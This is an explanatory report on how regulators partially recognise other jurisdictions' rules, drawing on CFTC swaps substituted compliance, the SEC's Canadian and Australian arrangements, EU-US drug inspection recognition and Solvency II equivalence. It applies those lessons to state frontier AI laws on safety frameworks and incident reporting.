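# Partial recognition of other jurisdictions' rules, from swaps regulation to frontier AI incident reporting

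## What it means to recognise another regime only in part

A regulator partially recognises another jurisdiction's rules when it accepts them for some of a firm's duties and applies its own rules to the rest. Financial regulators have long done this with banks, brokers and dealers that work in several countries. In 2025 and 2026 California, New York and Illinois wrote a version of it into their laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Those laws require developers to publish a safety framework and report dangerous incidents, and a developer with customers worldwide may owe similar duties to several governments. How partial recognition works, and why regulators use it, will determine whether one government could accept incident reports made under another's law while still insisting on its own rules for the framework.

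The difficulty starts when one firm is subject to two sets of rules. Schwartz (2013), in *The CFTC's Cross-Border Guidance for Swaps and Substituted Compliance Regime*, gives the example of a swap, a contract to exchange future payments, between the New York head office of an American dealer and the Paris head office of a French one. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US derivatives regulator, applies its rules to the trade. If the EU likewise applied its rules to its own dealers' trades, the two dealers would have to cope with every material difference between the US and EU rules on a single contract.

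Suppose the French dealer already obeys EU law, and the CFTC must decide what else to require of it. The CFTC is the recognising authority, meaning the regulator whose own rules would otherwise apply, and EU law is the other regime.

The CFTC could apply all its own rules to foreign firms. Trade lawyers call this national treatment, because foreign and local firms face the same rules. It leads to duplication, even where the two rulebooks match. Verdier (2011), in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*, notes that a company selling securities under identical disclosure rules in two countries might still have to file twice, pay two sets of fees, hire lawyers in both places and answer two rounds of questions from officials. Firms may also take their business elsewhere. In October 2013 the CFTC began requiring many firms to clear swaps through a central counterparty, before it had accepted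 any foreign clearing rule as a substitute. Schwartz reports that some non-US firms responded by avoiding American dealers.

An authority could also accept the other regime in full. The EU came close to this with its "passport" for banks, part of the programme to complete the single market by 1992. A bank licensed in one member state could serve customers in the others without a new licence or a second prudential supervisor. Iceland, a country of about 320,000 people, gained the same access through the European Economic Area, and its banks took deposits in Britain and the Netherlands. EU rules set a minimum level of deposit insurance but did not explicitly specify how countries should fund it. After the banks collapsed in 2008, Verdier recounts, Iceland's deposit insurance fund held only a tiny fraction of the money that savers in the two countries were claiming from it.

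The CFTC chose a course between these two. It sorted its requirements into duties on the whole firm and duties on each trade, and planned to compare foreign rules with its own requirement by requirement. Schwartz called this a "mix-and-match approach" and expected it to leave many firms complying with parts of both rulebooks. Partial recognition therefore spares a firm duplicate compliance where the two regimes overlap, but the firm still has to follow both.

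Harmonisation, in which governments rewrite their rules until the rules match, would remove the problem, but it is slow and no regulator can do it alone. The European Commission turned to recognition in the 1980s after realising that a common market built on uniform rules would take decades.

### Terms for recognition, and how pre-emption differs

The terms in this field overlap because each describes a different part of the same arrangement.

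*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) defines mutual recognition as an agreed transfer of regulatory authority from the country where a transaction takes place to the country that the product, person or firm comes from. The parties are generally sovereign states, but they can also be units of a federation. "Recognition" means treating the other system as equivalent, compatible or at least acceptable, and "mutual" means that both sides do so at once. A country can also recognise another's system without being recognised in return. By 2008, more than 200 foreign financial firms and six foreign markets were operating in Australia under provisions that, as Verdier notes, Australia had adopted unilaterally.

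Regulators usually accept another regime only after finding its rules equivalent to their own or, in the looser American term, comparable. A country could recognise foreign rules unconditionally, but regulators seldom do. Comparable rules need not be equally strict. In 2007, Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson, two officials of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed admitting foreign stock exchanges and brokers on the basis of their home countries' rules. They accepted that a foreign system might qualify even if it protected investors less extensively than US law.

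Under substituted compliance, a firm meets a US duty by obeying a comparable foreign rule. Schwartz traces the term to that proposal, and the CFTC adopted the term for swaps. Before a firm can rely on the foreign rule, the CFTC must issue a comparability determination, a formal finding that the rule is close enough to its own.

A deemed-compliance clause achieves a similar result by statute, without negotiation between governments. It treats a firm as complying with one law if it complies with another that an official has designated. California's frontier AI law has such a clause for federal incident-reporting rules. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer that opts for the federal rule and then breaks it also violates the California statute, so the state can still punish the developer.

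Pre-emption differs from partial recognition because it ends the state duty, whatever state officials think of the federal rule. Under a deemed-compliance clause, the state duty stays in force, and state officials choose which federal rules can satisfy it and can later withdraw that recognition. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes proposals by some Republicans in Congress to limit or pre-empt state AI regulation. If Congress passed a version that covered incident reporting, the states' deemed-compliance clauses on that subject would become redundant. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws is weaker. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. A state statute stays in force under such pressure unless a court strikes it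 down or the legislature repeals or amends it.

### Which duties, for whom, and on what conditions

Any scheme of partial recognition has to answer three questions:

1. Which duties does it cover?
2. Which firms or dealings can use it?
3. On what conditions does the acceptance begin, continue and end?

Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that all recognition is "managed" in this way, and they describe four dimensions along which governments adjust it. Prior conditions are the requirements the other system must meet at the outset. Automaticity concerns how much each entrant must still be checked afterwards. For example, a country may accept another's professional training in general but still ask a particular applicant to make up a gap. Scope covers what the entrant may then do, and for which customers. Ex post guarantees, including mutual monitoring, dispute settlement and the right to withdraw,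 compensate the recognising authority for the control it has given up.

A government can trade one dimension of recognition against another. If it doubts that the other regime is equivalent, it can begin with a narrow scope and widen it later after seeing the results. Nicolaidis and Shaffer cite the North American Free Trade Agreement as a case where a narrower initial scope served as a test. The EU more often relaxed the conditions required before recognition and adjusted how automatic recognition was.

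An authority deciding which duties to recognise must also choose whether to accept the foreign rule or only a foreign body's check that a firm has followed the authority's own rule. The 1997 agreement between the United States and the EU mostly covered checks. A European laboratory could certify that a product met American standards, but those standards still applied. Manufacturers could therefore still face two sets of requirements, and the laboratories had to learn both. In 2004 the European Commission reviewed its experience with such "traditional" agreements and concluded that they had proven unattainable. It contrasted them with "enhanced" agreements, which rest on standards that both sides treat as equivalent. This experience suggests that firms save little when an authority accepts foreign inspections but keeps its own rules.

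The SEC answered all three questions in some detail in its arrangement with Australia, signed in August 2008. On duties, it offered Australian exchanges and brokers broad exemptions from US regulation but kept US anti-fraud law and its own power to bring administrative proceedings. On firms and dealings, the arrangement covered markets run by the Australian Stock Exchange and the brokers that took part in them. The brokers could deal only with "qualified investors", meaning various financial institutions and companies or individuals with at least $25 million invested. The SEC was evidently unwilling to let in ordinary retail customers, although Tafara and Peterson had been willing to do so.

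The conditions were the longest part of the arrangement. SEC and Australian staff assessed each other's core principles beforehand. Australian firms had to warn American investors that most US rules did not protect them. Two side agreements committed the regulators to share inspection reports, trading records and evidence for enforcement. The regulators would review comparability at least every five years, and either could end the arrangement on 60 days' written notice.

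Nobody used the scheme. The financial crisis intervened, and several of the scheme's supporters left the SEC. Verdier, writing more than two years later, found that the agency had granted no exemptions. The arrangement is good evidence of the limits a cautious regulator wants, but not of how well those limits work.

### Why regulators hold back part of their rules

Verdier attributes this caution to two features of recognition. The first is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains when its firms can enter foreign markets, but supervising those firms well costs money, and some of the customers it protects live abroad. Each government would therefore like the others to supervise carefully while it spends less on supervision itself. The second is that the recognising authority can read a foreign statute but cannot easily judge the expertise, independence or zeal of the officials who apply it,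 or whether they take harm to foreigners as seriously as harm at home. Careless supervision may stay hidden until the losses are catastrophic, as in Iceland.

This second problem affects which duties a regulator can safely leave to another regime. Verdier separates older schemes, which accepted foreign rules on matters such as prospectuses, from newer ones, which rely on foreign supervision of the firm itself, and finds greater uncertainty in the newer ones. On that reasoning, a duty to file a document should be easier to recognise than a duty governing a firm's daily operations. AI incident reporting fits the first category only imperfectly, because a regulator can examine the reports it receives but cannot easily detect when a developer has failed to write one. A published safety framework is also a document, but much of its value depends on whether the developer follows it.

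Nicolaidis and Shaffer put more weight on institutions and politics. Regulators give up control when they have built confidence by exchanging information and working together, which takes staff time that many agencies lack. Agencies also guard their missions. After the 1997 agreement, US trade officials pressed for results while the Food and Drug Administration and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration obstructed parts they thought might compromise safety. No American industry group pushed to make the agreement work for electrical goods. Most US producers already knew how to meet the American certification rules and benefited from their European competitors' difficulties with them.

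A narrow scope may reflect prudence or protectionism, and outsiders often can't tell which. The EU's experience in finance involved some of both. Alongside the passport, the directives let each member state impose certain extra requirements in the "general good" on firms from elsewhere in the Union. Verdier reports that governments used this room to shield their own markets, so much so that the passport was of limited use outside areas such as banking. The directive on investment services tried to confine local conduct rules to dealings with non-professional investors, but it largely failed because it left member states significant discretion to define who counted as a professional. The European Commission and the Court of Justice had to police how member states used these powers. Where no such court has authority over both regimes, a loosely worded reservation could undo most of what the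 recognising authority had agreed to accept.

### The same technique in frontier AI laws

Regulators and legislatures use partial recognition in three settings: between countries, as with the SEC and Australia; between a state and the federal government; and between a general law and a sectoral one, as when a cybersecurity law for the whole economy accepts the incident report that a bank already owes its financial supervisor. The frontier AI clauses enacted so far are of the state–federal kind, and none covers the law of a foreign country.

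Only part of Verdier's argument applies in that setting. A state that accepts a federal rule is not trading market access with the federal government, so neither side has a reciprocal promise to break. State officials may still doubt that a federal agency will enforce its rule vigorously, and California partly addresses this concern by treating a breach of the federal rule as a state violation. Recognising a foreign AI law would raise both problems in full.

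A state could accept or hold back only a few duties. The main one is the frontier AI framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, such risks are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the bill sets no particular standard for what the developer must disclose. Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model or its malicious misuse. California requires these reports within 15 days of discovery, or within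 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's in many respects but, as Pozza, Scott and White point out, gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident. Illinois also requires an independent audit.

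## Earlier partial schemes in securities, medicines and insurance

Three older schemes, all still running, show which parts of another regime regulators have accepted and which they have not. Since 1991 the SEC has let Canadian companies sell securities in the United States with a Canadian prospectus. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its EU counterparts have relied on each other's factory inspections since 2017, after a 1998 attempt that had little effect. Since 2016 the European Commission has judged foreign insurance rules separately on three subjects, so a country can qualify on one and not on another.

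### Canadian prospectuses in the United States

A company that offers shares or bonds to the public normally has to publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. If it sells in two countries, it may have to write two prospectuses. The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS), in effect since 1 July 1991, spares eligible Canadian companies from writing a second one for the United States. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), they can register securities there, and file the regular reports that follow, using documents prepared largely under Canadian rules. The British Columbia Securities Commission's *Use of the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System by Canadian Issuers* also lists rights offerings and takeover bids among the transactions covered.

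The SEC also gave up most of its own review. It generally defers to the Canadian officials who have already examined the document, according to the law firm MLT Aikins' *Leveraging the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*. This saves companies a second round of questions.

The arrangement is reciprocal, so American companies can raise money in Canada with documents that follow SEC requirements. The SEC's chairman said in May 1991 that the US rules would take effect only once the Canadian authorities had adopted theirs. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Regulation of the International Securities and Derivatives Markets* dates the Canadian policy to 28 June 1991, three days before the US rules took effect.

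The United States kept its own liability law. If a Canadian prospectus misleads American buyers, they can still sue under US securities law, and the SEC can bring a fraud case. California's deemed-compliance clause similarly preserves state enforcement.

The SEC also kept accounting reconciliation for some filings, so a company that reports under Canadian accounting principles must show how its main figures would differ under American ones. At the May 1991 meeting, the commissioners decided that the two accounting systems were not close enough to drop this requirement for equity. The chairman promised to propose that the requirement lapse after two years, by which time the SEC would better understand its costs and benefits.

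The distinction makes sense because investors choosing between Canadian and American shares need to compare profits, which is difficult if the companies calculate them differently. Different prospectus formats, by contrast, need not mislead anyone. The requirement outlasted the proposed two years. It now affects fewer companies, because the SEC accepts accounts prepared under international standards without reconciliation and most Canadian public companies have adopted those standards.

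Most evidence on results comes from people who use the system. Cleary Gottlieb cites the Business Law Section of the New York State Bar Association, which argued that abolishing it would raise disclosure costs, bring back administrative obstacles and reduce American investors' access to Canadian securities. These lawyers advise on such offerings, so they know the system well but also have a stake in it. The system's survival for 35 years is better evidence that it works tolerably well, especially compared with the SEC's 2008 arrangement with Australia, which nobody used.

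### Drug-factory inspections between the EU and the United States

Regulators inspect drug factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), which covers areas including raw materials, operating procedures and laboratory testing. A factory in Ireland that supplies both the European and American markets could expect visits from Irish and American inspectors checking much the same things.

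The first attempt to prevent this duplication was part of the EU–US deal of 1997. The two sides signed the *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and the United States* (published in 1999) in London on 18 May 1998, and it took effect on 1 December. Its drug annex, the *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, set a three-year transition in which the authorities would exchange reports and conduct joint training and inspections. A joint committee would then agree unanimously on which authorities were equivalent. After that, each side would normally endorse the other's inspection reports, including their conclusions on whether a factory complied.

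The authorities never fully implemented the 1998 annex. The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) replaced it and changed several of its terms. Each side now decides for itself which of the other's authorities to recognise. Accepting a report means relying on its "factual findings", a smaller commitment than endorsing its conclusions. The 1998 annex covered inspections before and after a drug's approval, but the 2017 annex requires routine acceptance only for inspections of drugs already on sale. An authority that wants a factory inspected before approval can ask its counterpart to do it.

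The FDA had to examine every national inspectorate in the EU. It checked whether each one had enough resources and trained inspectors, handled conflicts of interest properly and could act against unsafe products. Each authority submitted an audit report, four inspection reports, training records and an inventory of its factories. FDA experts had been observing audits in Europe since 2014, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), written by the FDA official responsible for global policy.

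The EU-US Joint Committee set deadlines for this work. Recognition would begin on 1 November 2017 if the FDA had assessed at least eight authorities. The annex would terminate on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had not assessed the rest, provided that those authorities had sent their papers on time. Recognition began on schedule. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists the dates on which the FDA accepted each country. The last was Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline.

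Neither side accepts the other's approval of a drug for sale. An inspector from either authority can observe whether a factory keeps its equipment clean or tests its ingredients, but approving a drug also requires judging how much risk patients should bear for a given benefit. The annex expressly preserves each importing country's right to choose its own level of health protection. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA still carried out 15 inspections in the EU to support decisions on drug applications, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*.

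Each side can also refuse a particular report, for example because of inconsistencies in it or defects found in the product. It can then ask the other authority for a new inspection and do the work itself if that authority declines. Either side may also inspect any factory in the other's territory. The EU-US Joint Committee described such visits as an exception to normal practice and required written notice beforehand, and the local authority may send its own inspectors along. An authority can also suspend its recognition of an inspectorate, although it normally continues to accept that inspectorate's earlier reports.

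The annex excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as veterinary immunological products such as animal vaccines. Its drafters postponed a decision on ordinary veterinary drugs, human vaccines and medicines derived from plasma. Veterinary drugs were added on 30 May 2023, when the FDA recognised 16 national authorities. The FDA completed the remaining assessments on 29 May 2026. The joint committee was supposed to consider human vaccines and plasma products by 15 July 2022, but as of June 2026 EMA still listed them as not covered, along with experimental medicines and advanced therapies. The annex that worked was therefore narrower than the 1998 annex, which had included vaccines from the start.

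By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. Abdoo adds that EU authorities had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at theirs. The professional society RAPS reports that the FDA found the agreement let it cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019.

Use of the scheme has grown since. *Drug Safety* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that European reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections in fiscal year 2019, more than 160 in 2020 and almost 200 in 2023. For 2025, the FDA reported recognising 392 routine inspections by foreign authorities, 368 of them in the EU and 24 in the United Kingdom, which has its own agreement. The 2025 figure includes animal drugs, which GAO's figures exclude, so the growth is somewhat smaller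 than it appears.

In 2025, FDA inspectors still made 199 routine visits in the EU and 28 prompted by a specific concern. These totals include visits to medical-device factories, which the agreement does not cover. The trade article *More FDA Inspections again* cites a survey of 26 drug companies and two national associations in which FDA inspections in the EU rose in 2023. About three quarters of those inspections fell within the agreement's scope.

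Much of that rise was probably a recovery from the pandemic. GAO counted 69 FDA inspections in Germany in 2019, one in 2021 and 20 in 2023. The 2023 total was 71% lower than in 2019, while all FDA inspections abroad fell by 36%. In Switzerland, which had no such agreement with the FDA until 2023, inspections rose from 29 to 37 over the same period. This is the pattern one would expect if recognition reduced the number of inspections, but two countries are too few to establish that it did.

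FDA officials gave GAO several reasons why the agency still inspects some plants in Europe. A European inspection may have looked at something different, or a confidential informant may have raised a concern. European authorities sometimes lack the staff to meet an American request in time. The FDA also regulates sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as drugs, while European regulators treat them as cosmetics and would have no drug inspection to share.

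The agreement was also meant to free inspectors for riskier factories elsewhere, but the evidence that it did so is weaker. FDA inspections in India fell from 305 in 2019 to 212 in 2023, and those in China fell from 167 to 90, so the figures do not show a net shift of inspectors from Europe to Asia. However, the agency was short of experienced investigators and might have made even fewer visits without the European reports.

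Since 11 July 2019, importers in the EU have not had to repeat quality tests on human medicines made and tested in the United States, provided that each batch comes with a certificate. The EU extended this to veterinary medicines on 29 May 2026. The FDA and EU authorities have also begun to use each other's reports on factories in third countries such as India, although they decide case by case and have no duty to accept them. The FDA started in 2020, and EU authorities have been able to do so since October 2025, according to EMA.

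### Three separate findings under EU insurance law

The EU's Solvency II directive, which has applied since 1 January 2016, sets the capital that insurers must hold and the way authorities supervise them. An insurance group often has companies in several countries, and an insurer may itself buy insurance abroad, known as reinsurance, to cover part of its risks. The European Commission can therefore assess a foreign country's regime in three areas:

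- **Reinsurance (Article 172).** If a Spanish insurer buys cover from a company in an equivalent country, supervisors treat the contract as though an EU reinsurer had sold it.
- **Group solvency (Article 227).** A French group with a subsidiary abroad must show that the group as a whole has enough capital. If the subsidiary's country is equivalent, the group can use the local capital rules for that part of the calculation and need not rework the figures under EU rules.
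- **Group supervision (Article 260).** Where the parent company is outside the EU, European supervisors can rely on the supervision that the group already receives in the parent's country.

The areas differ in how much oversight the EU gives up. A finding on group solvency allows foreign figures in a calculation that an EU supervisor still oversees. A finding on group supervision transfers much of the oversight to foreign officials, so the EU depends on how diligently they work year after year.

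A full finding has no end date, but the directive also allows time-limited findings for countries still moving towards equivalence. "Temporary" findings, on reinsurance and group supervision, had to end on 31 December 2020. "Provisional" findings, on group solvency, last ten years and can be renewed. According to a European Commission memorandum, all of these findings have the same effect while they last.

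Japan and the United States ended up with different combinations:

| Area | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reinsurance (Article 172) | Temporary finding, ended 31 December 2020 | No finding; a separate EU–US agreement applies |
| Group solvency (Article 227) | Provisional finding from 2016, renewed to 31 December 2035 | Provisional finding from 2016, renewed to 31 December 2035 |
| Group supervision (Article 260) | No finding | No finding; the same EU–US agreement applies |

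The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) 2016/310* (2016), made in November 2015, accepted Japan's rules on reinsurance until the end of 2020 and its rules on group solvency for ten years. The reinsurance recognition expired on schedule because the directive allowed no extension; nobody had found that Japan's rules had deteriorated. In a joint statement with the EU authorities, Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA, 2020) attributed the expiry to differing timelines, and the EU side welcomed Japan's progress on new solvency rules. Switzerland and Bermuda, by contrast, have full recognition for reinsurance, according to EU Monitor.

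The United States obtained similar benefits by treaty. According to the *Supervisory Statement on supervision of reinsurance concluded with third country insurance* (2023) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, the EU–US agreement gives EU and US reinsurers easier access to each other's markets. It also leaves group-wide supervision to the authorities in the parent company's jurisdiction. Only group solvency depends on a finding by the European Commission.

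The provisional findings on group solvency covered six countries. *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) 2015/2290* (2015) covered Australia, Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the United States, and a separate decision covered Japan. All six findings were due to expire at the end of 2025. European insurers' trade association, Insurance Europe, argued that renewal was key to their competitiveness abroad.

The European Commission renewed the American finding first, extending it to 31 December 2035 in *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) 2024/1763* (2024), adopted on 14 March 2024. It explained that businesses needed certainty well in advance and that it already had the necessary information on the United States. On 17 September 2025, its *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) …/… on the renewal of the determination* (2025) extended the findings for Brazil, Japan and Mexico to the same date. According to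 Europalov, the Official Journal published that decision on 23 December 2025, little more than a week before the old findings expired.

Neither renewal covers Australia or Canada. The Commission had said in 2024 that it would decide on the remaining countries after receiving EIOPA's assessment of each, so the omission does not by itself mean that it let the findings on those two countries lapse.

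To renew a finding, the Commission had to conclude only that the country still met the criteria for provisional recognition, not that it had reached full equivalence. Japan was still introducing its new solvency regime when the Commission renewed its finding, and by 2035 Japan's provisional status will have lasted 20 years. However, the Commission can review any finding early and amend or repeal it.

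Little is known about how much these findings save insurers or whether they have weakened supervision. Only two stakeholders commented on the 2025 proposal, both in favour, which suggests the policy is uncontroversial but is not evidence of how it affects policyholders.

### What the three dividing lines have in common

In each scheme, the recognising authority mostly accepts information from the other jurisdiction but leaves the decisions that depend on it to its own side. The SEC accepts a Canadian prospectus, but American courts decide whether it misled American investors. The FDA accepts a French inspector's findings about a factory but decides for itself whether the drug can be sold. An EU supervisor accepts the capital figures of a Brazilian subsidiary and still judges whether the group that owns it is sound.

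Group supervision under Article 260 goes further, because the EU accepts another authority's continuing oversight of a firm. Japan and the United States both received findings on group solvency, but neither received one under Article 260, which is consistent with Verdier's doubts about relying on foreign supervision.

The FDA assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately, even though all of them apply EU law, because it needed to know whether particular inspectors were competent. For American insurance, the Commission made one finding for the whole country, although each state has its own supervisor. It was accepting a method of calculating capital, and every state has adopted the same model law on that subject.

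The three schemes also differ in how recognition ends. The MJDS has no expiry date. Drug inspectorates keep their status as long as they meet the criteria, with an audit every five or six years. Fixed-term insurance findings require the Commission to reassess the foreign rules, but a rigid deadline can also end recognition for reasons unrelated to the quality of those rules, as Japan's experience with reinsurance shows. None of the three divides a single firm's duties as finely as substituted compliance later did for swap dealers.

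The 2017 drug annex is a useful model for AI incident reports in that an authority could rely on the facts in a report made under another regime while keeping its right to ask questions, investigate and act. But a government inspector who has visited the factory writes a drug inspection report, whereas an AI developer writes its own incident report. In that respect, an incident report is closer to a Canadian prospectus, which a company writes about itself and for which the United States kept its own liability law.

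## How swaps rules were divided into entity-level and transaction-level duties

The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013) sorted 15 kinds of duty on swap dealers into four groups. For each group, the agency decided whether a foreign dealer had to follow the US rule, could follow a comparable foreign rule instead, or was exempt. The treatment often depended on the counterparty, the firm on the other side of the trade.

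### Why the CFTC needed a division

The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on 21 July 2010, required swap dealers to register with the CFTC and gave the agency power over how they trade, report and manage risk. These provisions applied to activities abroad only if the activities had a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, US commerce, or if the CFTC needed the provisions to prevent evasion.

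The near-collapse of the American insurer AIG had shown how trades made abroad could endanger the United States. An AIG subsidiary sold credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The subsidiary ran much of this business from London, with non-US customers, and AIG guaranteed its obligations. When the swaps lost heavily in 2008, AIG avoided default only with more than $112.5 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and nearly $70 billion from the Treasury.

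Foreign dealers with enough swap business tied to the United States had to register, and they then had to meet every substantive duty the Act placed on dealers. By 12 July 2013, 35 non-US dealers had registered provisionally, all but one of them banks or affiliates of banks that already had a supervisor at home. Applied without limit, the US rules would have governed a German bank's trade with a Dutch pension fund. But if the CFTC had exempted all trades made abroad, another company could have run up losses as AIG did.

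The agency apparently leaned towards US rules at first. *CFTC relaxes cross-border rules after commissioner backlash* reports that the chairman, Gary Gensler, was understood to have accepted substituted compliance to get the proposed guidance through, after other commissioners objected to an earlier version.

People who wrote to the CFTC before it published that proposal came up with the idea of sorting duties by type. They argued that rules on capital, record-keeping and compliance officers should cover the whole firm because these were part of its core operations. They wanted rules on margin, the collateral that each side posts against default, to apply trade by trade and only to swaps with US counterparties. The CFTC accepted the distinction but not all the conclusions they drew from it.

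### The duties in each group

An entity-level requirement binds the dealer as a whole firm. The CFTC listed six of these and split them in two.

The First Category contains duties meant to keep the dealer from failing. A dealer must hold enough capital to absorb losses. It must appoint a chief compliance officer, who reports to the board or a senior officer and files a certified compliance report with the CFTC. It must run a risk-management programme that also covers supervising staff, preventing conflicts of interest and recovering from disasters. It must keep full records of its swaps, generally for the life of each swap plus five years.

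The Second Category mostly serves the CFTC's own surveillance of the market. Dealers must report each swap to a swap data repository, a central database open to regulators. Dealers with large positions in swaps linked to any of 46 US-listed commodity futures contracts must also report those positions separately, under what the CFTC calls large trader reporting. The remaining duty is to keep records of complaints and sales material. The CFTC first placed these with the dealer's other records in the First Category, but moved them because it did not want foreign rules to govern them when the customer was American.

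A transaction-level requirement attaches to each swap. Category A contains eight:

1. **Clearing.** The parties put a standard swap through a clearing house, which protects each of them against the other's default.
2. **Margin and segregation.** The parties to an uncleared swap post collateral, and the counterparty can ask for a third party to hold what it has posted.
3. **Trade execution.** The parties make certain standard swaps on a regulated exchange or trading platform.
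4. **Relationship documentation.** The dealer has a written agreement with each counterparty on the terms that govern their trading.
5. **Portfolio reconciliation and compression.** The two sides compare their records, resolve differences and cancel swaps that offset each other.
6. **Real-time public reporting.** The public can see the price and other details soon after the trade.
7. **Trade confirmation.** Dealers confirm the terms with each other by the end of the next business day.
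8. **Daily trading records.** The dealer keeps enough information to reconstruct each trade.

Category B contains only the external business conduct standards, which protect customers. They require a dealer to check that the customer is eligible to trade, to disclose material information about the swap and, if it recommends a swap, to judge whether the swap suits that customer.

The CFTC admitted that this sorting took some judgement. It could have called clearing and margin entity-level duties, because they reduce a dealer's risk of failure. Calling them transaction-level let the CFTC drop them for some trades and keep them for others. An entity-level duty covers all of a dealer's swaps, and the CFTC could relax it only by accepting a foreign rule in its place.

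### What a foreign dealer had to follow

The table applies to a registered dealer based outside the United States. Where it shows substituted compliance, the US rule applied until the CFTC issued a comparability determination.

| Duty | US person | Non-US affiliate guaranteed by a US person | Other non-US person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Category: capital, compliance officer, risk management, most records | Substituted compliance | Substituted compliance | Substituted compliance |
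| Second Category: reporting to a swap data repository | US rules | US rules | Substituted compliance, if the CFTC has direct access to the data |
| Second Category: records of complaints and sales material | US rules | Substituted compliance | Substituted compliance |
| Second Category: large trader reporting | US rules | US rules | US rules |
| Category A: clearing, margin, trading, confirmation and the rest | US rules | Substituted compliance | Neither required |
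| Category B: business conduct towards customers | US rules | Neither required | Neither required |

The CFTC counted a foreign branch of an American bank as a US person because a branch is legally part of the bank. But a foreign dealer trading with the foreign branch of a registered American bank could use substituted compliance for Category A and had no duties under Category B. The CFTC reasoned that the trade took place in another country, whose regulator had its own interest in it, and that US regulators already oversaw the branch.

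American dealers got much less relief from the US rules. A dealer in New York had to follow all of them even when its customer was foreign. Industry groups complained that this would put American dealers at a disadvantage abroad. The CFTC replied that these firms ran their dealing businesses from the US, and that having foreign customers did not reduce its obligation to supervise them.

### One swap with three counterparties

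Suppose a German bank registered with the CFTC as a swap dealer makes the same trade with three insurers. In each trade, the bank pays a fixed rate of interest in euros for ten years and receives a floating rate, a type of swap that the CFTC requires firms to clear. The first insurer is in Chicago. The second is its Irish subsidiary, whose payments the parent has guaranteed. The third is Dutch and has no American backing.

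In all three cases the bank can follow its home rules on capital, compliance officers, risk management and general records, once the CFTC has found them comparable. These duties protect against the bank's failure, which is equally likely whichever insurer it trades with.

For the trade with the Chicago insurer, the bank must follow every other relevant US rule, even where the EU has a comparable one. It must submit the swap by the end of the day to a clearing house that the CFTC has registered or exempted. If a US-regulated platform has made this type of swap available, the trade must take place there. The bank must also report the trade to a US-registered repository, make sure the price becomes public and follow the US business conduct standards.

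The CFTC let firms follow foreign rules in trades with Americans if those rules were "essentially identical" to its own. On 11 July 2013 its staff decided that EU rules on confirmation, reconciliation, compression, valuation and dispute resolution met this test. The decision covered uncleared swaps, so it would help the bank only if the swap it sold the Chicago insurer was too unusual to clear.

The Irish subsidiary is a foreign company, but its American parent must pay if it cannot. The Category A duties therefore apply, although the bank can meet them by following any EU rules that the CFTC has found comparable. The US business conduct standards do not apply, because the CFTC reasoned that Irish and German regulators have a stronger interest in how a German bank treats an Irish customer. The bank must still report the swap to a US-registered repository.

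For the Dutch insurer, the CFTC requires nothing under Category A or B. The bank must still report the swap, but it could report to a European repository if the CFTC had recognised the EU's reporting rules and had direct access to the data.

The CFTC therefore used two methods to give way to foreign law. For the Irish trade, it kept its clearing duty but agreed to accept a comparable EU rule in its place. For the Dutch trade, it dropped the duty without checking whether European law was comparable. Only the first method is recognition in the sense used here. The second limits the reach of the US rule and is safe only if the trade poses little risk to the United States.

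A dealer may not know whether an American parent guarantees a customer's swaps, so the CFTC let dealers rely on a written statement from the customer. When a foreign firm and a US person trade anonymously on a registered American platform and the swap is cleared, the CFTC generally requires nothing more of the foreign firm under Category A, except some record-keeping if it is a dealer.

### Why the CFTC recognised risk management more readily than swap data

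The CFTC gave two reasons for accepting foreign rules on risk management. First, foreign dealers probably did most of their swap business at home, so their home regulators had the main relationship with them. Second, risk management covers the whole firm, and a bank can't easily run one programme for American customers and another for everyone else. Since nearly all the foreign dealers belonged to supervised banking groups, the CFTC could expect that a competent authority was already checking their programmes.

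A foreign rule on risk management serves the CFTC's purpose if it keeps the dealer solvent, even if the CFTC does not regularly read the dealer's internal policies. Reporting rules are different because their purpose is to give the regulator information. If a German bank reports its swaps to a European database that the CFTC cannot access, the reports serve the EU's purpose but not the CFTC's, however similar their rules are.

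The CFTC required direct access before it would recognise foreign reporting, which meant at least real-time electronic access with no legal obstacle. The foreign database also had to contain enough of the same data fields for the CFTC to compare the records with those from other repositories and add them together. Without those shared fields, officials might have access to ten databases and still not know how much one bank owed.

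US rules required dealers to report the identity of each counterparty. Some countries' privacy laws allowed this only with the counterparty's consent, and others prohibited it outright. The CFTC encouraged firms and regulators facing a genuine conflict to consult its staff, but it offered no general solution.

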